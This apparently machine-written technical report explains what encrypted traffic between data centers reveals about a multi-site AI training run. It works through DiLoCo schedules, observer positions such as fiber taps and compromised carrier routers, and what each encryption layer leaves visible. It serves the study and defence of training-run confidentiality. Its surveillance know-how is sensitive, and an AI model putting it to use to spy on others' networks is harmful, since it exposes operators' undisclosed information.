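# What encrypted synchronization traffic between data centers reveals about a training run

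## Background: training at several sites over encrypted links

Developers of large AI models increasingly train a single model in more than one data center at once. Each site works on its own copy of the model, and the sites exchange updates over long-distance fiber to keep the copies in agreement. Encryption hides the content of these updates from outsiders, but it does much less to hide the volume, timing and rhythm of the traffic, which depend on the model and how it is trained. Someone who records the encrypted traffic may therefore be able to infer facts about the training run that the developer has not disclosed. This applies encrypted traffic analysis, an older branch of computer security, to machine learning.

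### Parameters, steps and synchronization

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. Training starts from parameters that are close to random. The training software takes a batch, which is a small portion of the training data, runs the model on it and measures the error of the model's predictions. It then computes the gradient, a list with one number for each parameter, showing how the error would change if that parameter went up slightly. The software uses these numbers to adjust each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. Each such update is called a step, and a run consists of many thousands of steps.

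Training a large model on one group of chips would take far too long, so developers run several copies of the model side by side. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes this method, data parallelism, in which each copy receives its own share of the data, updates its own parameters and then synchronizes them with the other copies. Two copies that process different batches compute different gradients, so their parameters no longer match after one step. Without synchronization, after a thousand steps they would be two different models, each trained on only half of the data. Synchronization brings the copies back into agreement, usually by averaging what they have computed.

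The sites exchange a lot of data because a gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Unless the developer compresses it, the message is about as large as the model. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company account of two linked data centers, explains that the graphics processors (GPUs) training the model must all share their results and then all update the model at the same time, so one slow connection leaves the rest idle. An operator therefore has a strong reason to send updates as soon as they are ready, which matters to anyone trying to learn about the run from the timing of its traffic.

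### Why one run occupies several sites

Electricity is the main obstacle to putting all the chips in one building, where they could exchange data fastest. The largest training runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much to a single customer. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explores an extreme case of splitting a run across sites, a 10-gigawatt run that would use the spare capacity of 23 existing gas power plants, with a data center near each. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, also cites cooling as a limit that pushes the biggest clusters beyond a single data center.

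Microsoft gives land and power as its reasons for building a second training site in Atlanta, roughly 700 miles from the first in Wisconsin (GeekWire, *What is an AI superfactory*). According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility, and the company has built a dedicated optical network to connect its sites. Neither of Microsoft's two accounts names a finished model trained across both sites.

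*Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) reports that Google trained that model family by synchronous data parallelism, in which all copies of the model combine their gradients at every step. The training ran on several groups of 8,960 chips each, "distributed across multiple datacenters". The hardware description gives no distances, so these data centers may have been on one campus or hundreds of miles apart.

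The best example of a run whose model size and locations are both known is a research project. Douillard (2026) reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, using a method in which sites rarely exchange updates. The sites needed only 2 to 5 gigabits per second between them, which ordinary connections between data centers can provide. Multi-site training is thus an established practice at the frontier, and it has been shown to work over long distances. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of today's largest runs depend on a long-distance link from day to day.

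### What encryption hides and what it leaves

Encryption in transit protects data as it travels from one place to another. The equipment at both ends of the link holds a secret key, which the sender uses to turn each message into random-looking bytes and the receiver uses to recover the message. An observer, meaning anyone who can record the encrypted traffic but cannot decrypt it, gets only those bytes. If the cipher is sound and the key stays secret, the observer cannot recover the gradients, however much traffic they record.

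Encryption leaves the approximate size of a message visible because common ciphers replace its bytes with the same number of other bytes and add a small, predictable amount for bookkeeping. If one message is ten times as long as another, it is still about ten times as long after encryption. To hide the difference, the sender would have to add meaningless bytes to the shorter message, which would take up capacity on the link.

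Encryption also preserves the timing of messages, because a cipher processes each message when it arrives and passes it on almost at once. Ciphers aren't designed to add delays, and the operator of a training link wants to avoid them.

The information that remains visible on an encrypted link is called metadata. *Encrypted Traffic Analysis* (2025), a set of lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, lists the addresses at both ends, the duration of a connection, the number and sizes of its packets (the small units in which networks carry data) and the time between them. The network layer at which the operator encrypts determines how much of this metadata an observer of the link can see.

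### Recognizing websites and chatbots by their traffic

Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from metadata without reading the content. *Conformal Prediction for Offensive Security* (Cherubin, 2026) gives the example of a messaging app. An eavesdropper who sees only the timing and number of a user's encrypted messages can, over time, infer that person's sleep patterns, social habits and perhaps closest contacts.

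The best-studied case is the recognition of websites. A browser fetches a page's text, pictures, scripts and other items in a characteristic order, so each page produces its own sequence of large and small transfers. In a technique called fingerprinting, an attacker loads a chosen set of sites many times over an encrypted connection, records the traffic and labels each recording with its site. The attacker then trains a classifier, a program that learns to assign recordings to labels, and applies it to somebody else's traffic. The data set that Cherubin used holds 1,000 recordings of each of 95 sites, and a further 40,716 recordings of other sites, which the classifier should recognize as belonging to none of the 95. All the recordings come from Tor, an anonymity network that sends data in units of one fixed size, but a classifier can still use the direction and timing of the units.

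Such attacks now approach 100% accuracy in the laboratory, but as Cherubin points out, it is much less clear whether they work outside it. Websites change, so a classifier trained today becomes less accurate over time, and laboratory recordings often come from one machine with one browser over a short period. Measurements on real traffic suggest that the attack may succeed only under special conditions, such as when the attacker is interested in only a few pages or people.

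AI services are open to the same kind of attack. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sent 60 prompts to each of ten language models, 100 times per prompt, and recorded the encrypted traffic. Their classifier identified the model from packet sizes, directions and times alone, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each model) of 97.7%, where guessing would give 10%. With 20 candidate models it still reached about 92%. Rewording the prompts lowered accuracy more, from 93.2% to 69.5% in that test.

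The researchers obtained these figures under favorable conditions. They ran ten public models on their own server, and the correct model was always among the candidates. Chatbot traffic also differs from the traffic on a training link. A chatbot's server sends its answer piece by piece as the model produces it, so the packets reflect word lengths and computing speed. In this experiment, the total volume and direction of the traffic identified the model only about 30% of the time, while bursts, meaning unbroken series of packets in one direction, did so about 94% of the time. Volume should be far more informative on a training link, since the size of an uncompressed update follows directly from the number of parameters. An operator can therefore learn little about its own link from a chatbot classifier's accuracy, except that encrypted AI traffic can be distinctive.

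### What a training link might give away, and to whom

An observer of an inter-site link, the fiber between two training sites together with the equipment at its ends, would want to know several things about the run behind the traffic:

- the model's size, as a parameter count
- its architecture, meaning the design of the formula that the parameters belong to
- the synchronization interval, which is the number of steps between two synchronizations of the same parameters
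- the step rate, or how many steps the run completes in a given time
- when the run starts and when it stops
- whether its schedule changes along the way

A rival company could use most of this information. The parameter count affects how much a model costs to train and run, and therefore what its developer can charge. The architecture and synchronization interval reflect design choices that other laboratories might copy, or at least stop spending money to test. If a run stops permanently, that suggests a new model is some months away, and repeated stops and restarts suggest problems with the run. These inferences are uncertain, but companies also make plans using weaker evidence.

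States have the same interest in foreign developers, and some also have an interest as regulators. Several regulatory schemes attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could evade such a threshold by dividing one run among several cloud providers, so that each sees only a modest job. The parts would still have to synchronize, so monitoring how much data a cluster exchanges, and with which addresses, might reveal the arrangement, although the providers would have to share what they see. Kryś and colleagues doubt that detection would be easy. During the training of INTELLECT-1, a model that many contributors trained over the Internet, synchronization happened only every 38 minutes, and a developer trying to avoid detection could lengthen or vary the interval. Regulators and spies would rely on the same signal, so a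 countermeasure against one will tend to work against the other.

Revealing all of this does less harm than the theft of the weights (the values of the model's parameters), because the weights give a thief a working model. Someone who could answer every question on the list, and knew for example that the model has 400 billion parameters, still could not produce any of its output. An operator should weigh the burden of countermeasures against this more limited harm.

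### A running example, and the state of the evidence

An invented training run with round numbers makes these questions easier to calculate with. Two sites train one dense model, which means that every parameter takes part in processing every input. (Many current models, Gemini 2.5 among them, use only some of their parameters at a time.)

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion |
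| Bytes sent per parameter | 2 |
| Duration of a step | 10 seconds |
| Synchronization interval (H) | 24 steps |
| Capacity of the inter-site link | 1.6 terabits per second |

One full copy of the model, in the form in which it crosses the link, therefore comes to

400 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 800 billion bytes, or 800 gigabytes.

The model is about 33 times as large as the one Google trained across four regions, and the link has at least 320 times the capacity of the connections in that project. The link is purpose-built, of the kind a large company would lay or lease.

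Nobody appears to have published a recording of the traffic between the sites of a frontier training run. The existing experiments are small. Some use a handful of machines in a laboratory. Others concern federated learning, in which each participant, such as a phone or a hospital, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting update, not the data, to a server. The server combines the updates into a new common model and sends it back for the next cycle.

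Federated learning resembles multi-site training in that participants compute locally and then exchange an amount of data that depends on the model. But the models in federated learning are usually far smaller, the participants can be numerous and unreliable, and their traffic often crosses ordinary networks. If a classifier does well on this traffic, the traffic contains a signal, but the classifier may do better or worse on traffic over a dedicated fiber between two data centers.

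The only figures available for a run on the scale of the example are calculated. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the risk of error comes from the assumptions behind it. If the calculation assumes 2 bytes per parameter but the operator sent 1, an observer who measured the traffic perfectly would still estimate the model at half its true size.

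## Predicting the traffic a training run sends between sites

An operator who knows the configuration of a run can calculate its traffic before the run begins. If the sites exchange whole updates at regular intervals, each site sends at a mean rate of

mean rate = f × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ (H × step duration),

where H is the synchronization interval in steps and f is a factor that depends on the number of sites. For two sites, f is 1. The formula gives only the average load on the link. How that load spreads over time depends on when the software sends each part of the update and on whether training continues in the meantime. Two runs with the same mean rate can therefore look very different to an observer.

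### Synchronization at every step

In synchronous data-parallel training, H is 1. If all the sites sent their gradients to one place for averaging, the connection to that place would become a bottleneck, so a common alternative is ring all-reduce. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues, 2024) explains this method step by step.

The N sites form a ring in which each one sends only to the next, and each site cuts its gradient into N equal parts. To begin, every site sends one part to its neighbor, a different part in each case. The neighbor adds the numbers it receives to its own and passes the sum on. After N − 1 such transfers, each site holds one part that contains the sum over all sites. The sites then pass these finished parts around the ring, which takes another N − 1 transfers, until everyone has all of them. Each site has now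 sent 2(N − 1) messages, and each message was 1/N of the gradient, so the total is

2(N − 1)/N × the size of the update.

With two sites, A sends the first half of its gradient to B while B sends the second half of its own to A. Each site adds the half it receives to its own matching half, and then they swap the summed halves. In total, each site sends and receives as much data as one full gradient. That amount rises to 1.5 times the gradient's size with four sites and 1.75 times with eight, and it stays below 2 times for any number of sites.

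In the running example, each site sends 800 gigabytes (GB) every 10 seconds. This averages 640 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or 40% of the link's capacity. At full speed the link carries 200 GB per second, so the transfer takes at least 4 seconds of every step.

The step can stay at 10 seconds only if the software sends the gradient while the chips are still computing. It can do this because a model consists of layers, which process the input one after another, and the software computes the gradient from the last layer back to the first. It can send each layer's part as soon as that part is ready. If the software waited for the whole gradient and the chips sat idle during the transfer, each step would take 14 seconds and the mean rate would fall by almost 30%, to 457 Gb/s. The operator therefore needs to know which method its software uses.

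The operator also needs to know how the software builds its rings. N is the number of sites only if each site first combines the gradients of its own copies, so that a single update crosses the link. If two sites instead run 32 copies each and all 64 form one ring, the ring crosses the link once in each direction. Each crossing then carries 2 × 63/64 of an update, nearly twice as much as when each site combines its gradients first.

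### DiLoCo: many local steps, then one exchange

Few long-distance links can carry a full update at every step. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, reduces the load by synchronizing less often. Arthur Douillard and others introduced it in 2023. Each site starts from the same parameters and takes H steps on its own data, using an ordinary optimizer (the rule that turns a gradient into a change of the parameters). It then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with:

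Δ = parameters at the last synchronization − parameters now.

The sites average these differences, called outer gradients or pseudo-gradients. A second, outer optimizer applies the average to the old parameters, and all sites continue from the result. The outer optimizer uses momentum, which carries part of its earlier updates forward, and this produces much better models than averaging the parameters.

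The outer gradient has one number for each parameter, so it is as large as an ordinary gradient. The inner optimizer's running statistics stay at each site and add no traffic. Because sites exchange outer gradients only once every H steps, DiLoCo divides the total traffic by H but leaves the size of each exchange unchanged.

With H = 24, each site in the example sends 800 GB every 240 seconds, a mean of 26.7 Gb/s. At full link speed, the transfer takes 4 seconds and is followed by 236 seconds of almost no traffic, so the peak rate is 60 times the mean. If the chips wait for the exchange to finish, the cycle lengthens to 244 seconds and the mean drops to 26.2 Gb/s, so whether computation overlaps with the exchange affects this prediction much less.

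Payload figures for a real model in *AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) agree with the calculation. Each synchronization during fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with about 8 billion parameters, carried 16.06 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. At 1 byte it carried 8.04 GB, slightly more than half, because every block of up to 4,096 numbers is sent with a scale factor needed to restore the original values. These figures count the model data that the training method exchanges. The number of bytes sent over the network also depends on the averaging software.

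H is much harder to guess from outside than the size of an update. Longer intervals reduce both traffic and quality. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* that the copies drift further apart between exchanges, so their average becomes a worse substitute for the update that constant synchronization would have produced. Their experiments mostly use H = 30. DiLoCo experiments by He and colleagues used H = 100 for fine-tuning and H = 500 for training from scratch. At H = 500, the running example would send one burst every 83 minutes and average only 1.3 Gb/s.

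### Streaming DiLoCo: the same volume in fragments

DiLoCo still needs a fast link for a few seconds at a time, then leaves it almost unused. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, spreads the load by splitting the model into fragments and synchronizing them at different steps. With 24 fragments and H = 24, the first fragment might synchronize at steps 1, 25 and 49, the second at steps 2, 26 and 50, and so on. Each parameter still synchronizes once every 24 steps, so the total volume is unchanged.

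Streaming DiLoCo also overlaps the exchange with computation. A site sends a fragment, keeps training, and applies the averaged result a few steps later. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), this short delay makes little difference to the model's quality.

In the example, one fragment of 33.3 GB leaves each site at every step. The mean rate is again 26.7 Gb/s. If the software spreads the transfer evenly over the whole step, the traffic is nearly flat. If it sends at full speed, each fragment takes a sixth of a second and the link is quiet for the remaining 9.8 seconds.

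| Schedule in the running example (calculated) | Sent by each site | Mean rate | Shape of the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 800 GB every 10 s | 640 Gb/s | at least 4 s of sending in every 10 s |
| Every 24 steps | 800 GB every 240 s | 26.7 Gb/s | one 4 s burst, with a peak 60 times the mean |
| Streamed in 24 fragments | 33.3 GB every 10 s | 26.7 Gb/s | nearly flat if paced |

The shape of the traffic affects what an observer can learn and how much extra traffic is needed to hide the schedule, since a steady flow has fewer gaps to fill.

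All three rows assume 2 bytes per parameter. Streaming DiLoCo can send its outer gradients at 4 bits, or half a byte, which would reduce the streamed flow to 8.3 GB per step and 6.7 Gb/s. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested such compression on a 2-billion-parameter model. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss (a measure of prediction error) by 0.09%, while 2 bits raised it by 32% and 1 bit by 83%. With their simple rounding, 4 bits seems close to the practical minimum, although they note that more advanced compression might do better.

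The streamed row also assumes that the software divides the model into equal fragments. The original method groups whole layers into fragments. If there are fewer fragments than steps in the interval, some steps send nothing and the traffic becomes uneven. Douillard, Rush and colleagues divide the model more finely, into the separate tables of numbers (tensors) that make up each layer. Their software takes the tensors from largest to smallest and adds each one to whichever fragment is smallest so far. This guarantees that the largest fragment is at most a third bigger than in the best possible division. In their tests, model quality was about the same as with the older methods, and the traffic was the steadiest.

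The one remaining exception, in their models of 5 and 9 billion parameters, was the embedding table, which turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers. It got its own fragment, much larger than the others, so one step in every 24 would carry noticeably more data. This would probably not happen in the running example. A table with 250,000 entries of 16,000 numbers each has 4 billion parameters and takes up 8 GB, well below the average fragment of 33.3 GB.

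### Decoupled DiLoCo: a synchronizer that does not wait

In all of these schedules, the sites move in lockstep, so a fault at one delays the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026 and used for the run across four regions of the United States, removes most of this delay. Its learners are groups of chips, and each group trains its own copy of the model. The learners exchange fragments with a central synchronizer, a program that runs on ordinary processors and keeps the reference copy of the parameters.

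After every step, a learner reports its progress to the synchronizer and continues training. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. It collects their versions of the fragment, merges them, applies the outer optimizer and sends the result to all learners. Each learner overwrites its own version when the result arrives.

The experiments used 24 fragments, H = 24 and an overlap of two steps, so at every step one fragment goes out and one comes back, and two are under way at any time. For two sites with one learner each, this gives the same volume as the streamed row of the table.

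With more learners, the traffic volume depends on where the synchronizer runs. The published design gives each learner its own part of the synchronizer, and the parts combine their data by all-reduce. If they combine data within each site first, one fragment per step still crosses the link in each direction. If the whole synchronizer runs at one site and serves four learners at the other, four fragments per step may have to cross in each direction.

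The quorum makes the timing harder to predict than the volume. It was usually a single learner, so the synchronizer could have gone ahead as soon as the fastest one reported. It generally waits a little longer, for a grace window, so that slower learners can contribute too. The window has to fit into the slack that the overlap leaves:

slack = overlap × step duration − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize).

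In the example, two steps of overlap last 20 seconds, and moving a fragment takes a fraction of a second at full link speed, so nearly all of that time is slack. In the experiments, the window could last up to one step, which here would shift an exchange by as much as 10 seconds. The operator can predict with some confidence how many fragments cross the link per minute, but not the second at which each one leaves.

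Without the grace window, even the number of exchanges can change. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained one model on two generations of chips, with the slowest learners about 18% behind the fastest, and added a further 10% variation in speed. With a quorum of one and no window, the synchronizer usually included only one learner in each exchange and synchronized much more often, and the resulting model was worse. With the window, several learners took part in each exchange and quality recovered.

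The researchers also simulated the connection speed needed to keep the chips computing 90% of the time when a 5-billion-parameter model is trained at two data centers with one-second steps. Synchronization at every step required 104 Gb/s, Decoupled DiLoCo 1.7 Gb/s, and Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit outer gradients 0.43 Gb/s. Decoupled DiLoCo reduces the required speed by more than the factor of 24 by which it reduces volume, partly because fragments can travel while the chips keep computing. With eight data centers, synchronization at every step required 183 Gb/s. This increase matches the ring formula, but the simulation already contains that formula, so the match is not an independent test of it.

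The real run across four regions used eight learners in the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains. Each exchange took no longer than a single step of computation, and training was about as fast as with all learners in one data center. Synchronizing at every step over the same connections was more than 10 times slower. The researchers call this comparison somewhat contrived, since a company planning such a large run would reserve enough capacity for it.

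### AutoLoCo: an interval that changes during the run

So far H has been a constant that the operator sets in advance. AutoLoCo, published in September 2026, chooses a new interval after every synchronization. It does this because developers usually lower the learning rate, which determines how far the parameters move at each step, as training goes on. The copies then drift apart more slowly and can go longer without an exchange.

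To decide whether a longer interval is safe, the software measures how far the copies have moved since the last exchange and how much of that movement remains after averaging. Movements in conflicting directions cancel out, so most of the movement remains only if the copies moved in a similar direction. The software compares both measurements with those from earlier intervals of the same run, allowing for the change in learning rate. If the copies agree better than usual, it tries a longer interval. If they agree much worse, it immediately shortens the interval by a factor of about 1.5. After two moderately bad results in a row, it shortens the interval by a factor of about 1.2.

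He and colleagues tested this on a 215-million-parameter model with eight simulated workers, each training its own copy, for 50,000 steps.

| Interval (steps) | Number of intervals |
|---|---|
| 500 | 7 |
| 550 | 5 |
| 600 | 5 |
| 650 | 5 |
| 700 | 5 |
| 750 | 45 |
| 250 (remainder) | 1 |

The interval rose in stages, reached its upper limit of 750 after 16,000 steps and stayed there until the run was almost over. The software never had to shorten it. The run synchronized 73 times, compared with 100 for DiLoCo at a fixed H of 500, and its final loss was slightly lower (2.784 against 2.802). Synchronizing at every step still gave the lowest loss, 2.723.

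Every exchange carried a full update, so only the spacing changed. If the running example's interval grew in the same proportion, from 24 steps to 36, the 800 GB bursts would come every 6 minutes instead of every 4, and the mean rate would fall from 26.7 to 17.8 Gb/s. The operator can calculate these limits in advance, but not when the changes will happen, because that depends on measurements the software makes during the run. The Quadratic Synchronization Rule, which He and colleagues used for comparison, avoids this difficulty by making the interval grow with the inverse square of the learning rate, so an operator who has planned the learning rate also knows the synchronization schedule. It needed only 41 synchronizations in the same test, but its final loss was higher, at 2.879.

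### Measured traffic

Luangsomboon and colleagues recorded the network traffic of four servers while they trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition model with 25.5 million parameters. The model is tiny by current standards, and the servers had no GPUs. All four were connected to a single switch, so the recordings don't show the effects of distance. They can still be used to check the forward calculation.

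In one experiment, three servers trained and sent their gradients to a fourth. Each gradient was 102 megabytes, and the training servers completed 10 steps in about 25 seconds, so the predicted mean traffic from each server was 326 megabits per second. The measured mean was about 340, roughly 4% higher.

The same recordings show how uneven the traffic is within a step. The link carried almost no traffic while the servers ran the model on their data. Then, as the servers computed the gradient, they sent one burst for each layer. The bursts became smaller because the last layers of ResNet-50 have the most parameters and their gradients are ready first.

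The researchers describe such traffic by its peak-to-mean ratio, which is the largest amount of data sent in any window of a given length divided by the average for windows of that length. For a single server, this ratio exceeded 100:1 over windows shorter than a millisecond and was around 60:1 over 5 milliseconds. In a second experiment, all four servers trained and exchanged gradients by ring all-reduce. The ratio fell below 40:1 for windows longer than 3 milliseconds because each server sent its data in quarters. The recording tool missed an estimated 2 to 5% of the packets at the busiest moments of this experiment. For one layer that the researchers examined closely, each server sent six bursts, which matches the 2(N − 1) transfers that the algorithm prescribes for four participants.

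Window length matters just as much in the running example, where synchronizing every 24 steps also gives a ratio of 60:1. The ratio holds for windows of up to 4 seconds, 800 times as long as in the ResNet-50 measurement. Over 10 seconds it is still 24:1. The streamed schedule without pacing also reaches 60:1, but only over windows of up to a sixth of a second. Over one second its ratio is 10:1, and over 10 seconds the traffic looks flat, so an operator who examines only 10-second averages could easily conclude that it has no rhythm.

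Research on larger models seems at first to contradict these results. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (Long, Gao et al., 2026) reports that flows between the chips of a training cluster send data at an almost constant rate nearly all the time. The paper aims to speed up network simulations by skipping these steady periods. They made up more than 99% of the flows' time in simulations of dense models, about 97.5% in simulations of models that use only some of their parameters at a time, and 98.8% in a recording from the real training of an 18-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs.

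The two findings are compatible because they describe different parts of the cycle. Training traffic is bursty over a whole step because it switches on and off. But the data-parallel flows in a large model are equal in size and exceed a gigabyte each, so each transfer has time to settle at a constant rate, whereas ResNet-50's bursts, at 10 megabytes or less, end almost immediately. The 800 GB burst in the example should therefore start abruptly, hold a constant rate and stop abruptly.

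This extrapolates from traffic inside a data center. Senders adjust their rate in response to network feedback, which takes longer to arrive over a long link. A round trip over the 700 miles between Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta would take at least 11 milliseconds. A 4-second burst allows for about 350 round trips, which should be plenty for the rate to settle. A fragment sent at full speed allows for only 15, so its rate may still be changing when the transfer ends.

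### Other traffic on the same link

Synchronization shares the link with other traffic, which can include checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state of training, from which the run can resume after a failure. It contains the parameters and the optimizer's statistics, which typically add two more numbers for each parameter. At 2 bytes per number, a checkpoint of the running example is 2.4 terabytes, three times the size of a synchronization burst. Many developers store the statistics at higher precision, which makes the checkpoint larger. A checkpoint crosses the link only if the operator keeps a copy at the other site. Sending one every hour would add an average of 5.3 Gb/s, a fifth of the mean load of the DiLoCo schedule.

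Recovery after a failure moves a similar amount of data. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a learner that has just joined or been away too long copies the parameters and optimizer statistics from a healthy learner, which may be at the other site. The copy has to arrive within H steps. In the example, this adds 100 GB per step to the usual 33.3 GB for up to 4 minutes, so traffic in one direction would rise to about four times its normal level. At full link speed, the whole transfer would take 12 seconds.

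The training data adds little traffic if it is text. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes typical training sets as terabytes in size and reports that Meta's LLaMA-3 took about 54 days to train. Streaming 10 terabytes over 54 days needs an average of 17 megabits per second, less than a thousandth of the synchronization traffic in the streamed schedule. Video would need far more. An operator may instead copy the data to both sites before training starts, which would put one large transfer on the link.

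Control messages are even smaller. AutoLoCo's measurements and decisions took up about 41 kilobytes per synchronization in total across all eight workers. After every step, a learner in Decoupled DiLoCo reports its step number and two counters for each of the 24 fragments, whether or not the synchronizer then collects a fragment from it. Each report contains 49 numbers, or about 400 bytes at 8 bytes each.

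## What an observer can record from an encrypted link

The patterns calculated so far describe what the training software sends. How much of a pattern an observer can record depends on where they measure the traffic and which network layer the operator encrypts. An observer who takes a reading only every few minutes misses much of the timing.

### Where an observer can sit

An observer can record the link most directly by tapping the fiber with a passive splitter, a small optical component that diverts part of the light into a second fiber and lets the rest continue. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya considers splitters that take 5% or 10% of the light. Taking 10% weakens the main signal by about half a decibel, enough to measurably raise the failure rate across a data center's many short links. The splitter adds no delay and sends nothing, so a drop in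 received light may be the only sign of it.

Leaked documents described in the Los Angeles Times' *NSA reportedly collecting data secretly from Google, Yahoo* (2013) show the US National Security Agency (NSA) collecting data from the fiber between Google's and Yahoo's own data centers, including entire copies of Yahoo email accounts. The companies did not encrypt all of those transmissions at the time. If they had, the NSA would have obtained only the sizes and times of the transmissions from the same position.

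An operator that leases fiber or capacity from a carrier also exposes its traffic to that carrier, since whoever controls the carrier's equipment along the route can record what passes through it. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* that three Chinese state-owned firms still had equipment, data center space and network connections in the United States after federal crackdowns.

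Intruders can take over a carrier's routers, the machines that forward packets between networks. The best-documented case is Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign active since at least 2021. According to NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory with agencies from 12 other countries, the intruders got in through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. They then turned on the routers' built-in mirroring, which copies passing traffic to another destination, and packet capture, which saves it to a file. They used packet capture on the networks of specific customers of Internet providers. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, adds that such routers are difficult to monitor and that the intruders often altered the routers' software to avoid detection.

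The group compromised hundreds of companies, including AT&T and Verizon, in search of phone records and intelligence on senior US officials, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). In the NSA's case study, the intruders were probably after network administrators' passwords. Neither account mentions AI training, but a mirrored copy of a training link's traffic would include packet sizes and times. The method remains in use. Greig's *China's 'Fire Ant' campaign used compromised Cisco routers* (2026) describes another group of China-based hackers that used routers to monitor organizations and break into others.

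Saving every packet of a training run is much harder than saving the packets of a few logins. During a burst in the running example, a 100-megabyte capture file would fill in half a millisecond. An intruder who wants only the timing of the bursts can record byte counts instead.

A neighbor on shared infrastructure, such as another customer of the same carrier, cannot record the run's packets. But if the neighbor's traffic passes through the same link as the run's, a burst that fills the link delays the neighbor's packets. The neighbor could in principle measure that delay to learn when bursts occur, but would learn little about their size. The purpose-built link in the running example has no such neighbors.

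Usage counters give the coarsest view. Network equipment counts the bytes that pass through each port, and carriers commonly collect the counts every five minutes for billing and planning, usually with a protocol called SNMP. The NSA says the Salt Typhoon intruders used SNMP to map and reconfigure devices, but doesn't describe them using it to measure traffic.

### What each layer of encryption leaves visible

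Networks handle data in layers. A program's data travels over a connection, the connection's data travels in Internet packets, and the packets travel in Ethernet frames. On long routes, an optical signal carries the frames. Each layer adds a header that the equipment uses to handle the data. Encryption at one layer hides what that layer carries but leaves readable whatever the equipment needs to deliver it.

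| Encryption | What an observer can still record |
|---|---|
| TLS | addresses of the machines, and the volume and timing of each connection |
| IPsec tunnel | addresses of the two gateways, packet sizes and times |
| MACsec | hardware addresses, frame sizes and times |
| Optical transport | a constant stream of equal frames |

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts each connection separately, so the observer can measure synchronization and checkpoints separately if they use different connections. If the software opens a connection for each pair of machines, the observer can also estimate how many machines take part from the number of connections.

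IPsec usually runs between two gateways, one at each site. The sending gateway encrypts each whole packet and puts it inside a new packet addressed to the other gateway. NTT, the Japanese telecommunications company, gives the link between a main office and its branches as a typical use. The tunnel hides which machines and connections the packets belong to, but an observer can still see packet sizes and times unless the operator adds an extension such as IP-TFS. The outer header also includes a running packet number, so an observer with an incomplete recording can tell how many packets are missing.

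MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames between two directly connected devices. Seaman (2022), in *MAC Privacy protection*, lists hardware addresses, frame sizes and transmission times as information that can expose users and their applications. When a link has a single device at each end, the two addresses never change and reveal little beyond who made the devices. Seaman also presents an optional remedy, MAC Privacy protection, which became part of the MACsec standard in 2023, according to IEEE's *802.1AE*.

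MACsec seems the most likely choice for the link in the running example. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* describes it as the protocol that protects medium- and long-distance links between data centers, and reports that it is moving into the optical transceivers for 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit connections. If the link uses MACsec, an observer on the fiber could record the size and time of every frame.

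Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* explains that each device on a route protected by MACsec decrypts the traffic before passing it on. An intruder who compromises one of those devices, such as a router, can therefore read the updates themselves unless the operator also uses TLS or IPsec inside the frames. With IPsec, the intruder can record only gateway addresses, sizes and times.

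Encryption at the optical transport layer is different because it can hide how much data the link is carrying. Carriers send many kinds of traffic over long fibers using the optical transport network (OTN), which ITU's *Evolution of optical transport networks* (2025) describes as the current generation of optical transport technology. OTN equipment sends fixed-size frames at a constant rate and adds filler when there is no data to send. Without encryption, an observer can tell the filler from the data. Electronic Design's *Securing the Optical Layer with OTN Encryption* explains that OTN encryption covers the whole payload of each frame, whatever type of traffic is inside. ITU's *Flexible OTN (FlexO) Common Elements* describes an optional encryption scheme for a newer version of the frames.

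Filler and data look the same once encrypted, so the stream on the fiber looks the same during a burst and during the pause that follows. Adva Network Security's *What is Layer 1 encryption* goes further and claims that encryption protects the entire bitstream, including metadata, but Adva sells this equipment. The conclusion that load is hidden is based on the design of the frames, not on a measurement of a training link. An operator can check it by comparing recordings of its own line from a burst and a pause.

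This protection covers only the path between the two encrypting devices. Nokia's *A protocol for Optical Data Unit service encryption* describes secure channels that run end to end even when the route crosses between carriers' networks, so the carriers in between would see only the constant stream. But the router that feeds the encrypting device still handles ordinary frames, and its port counter rises by 800 GB with every burst. A carrier that owns the encrypting device can also see the load.

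### Shared tunnels and split flows

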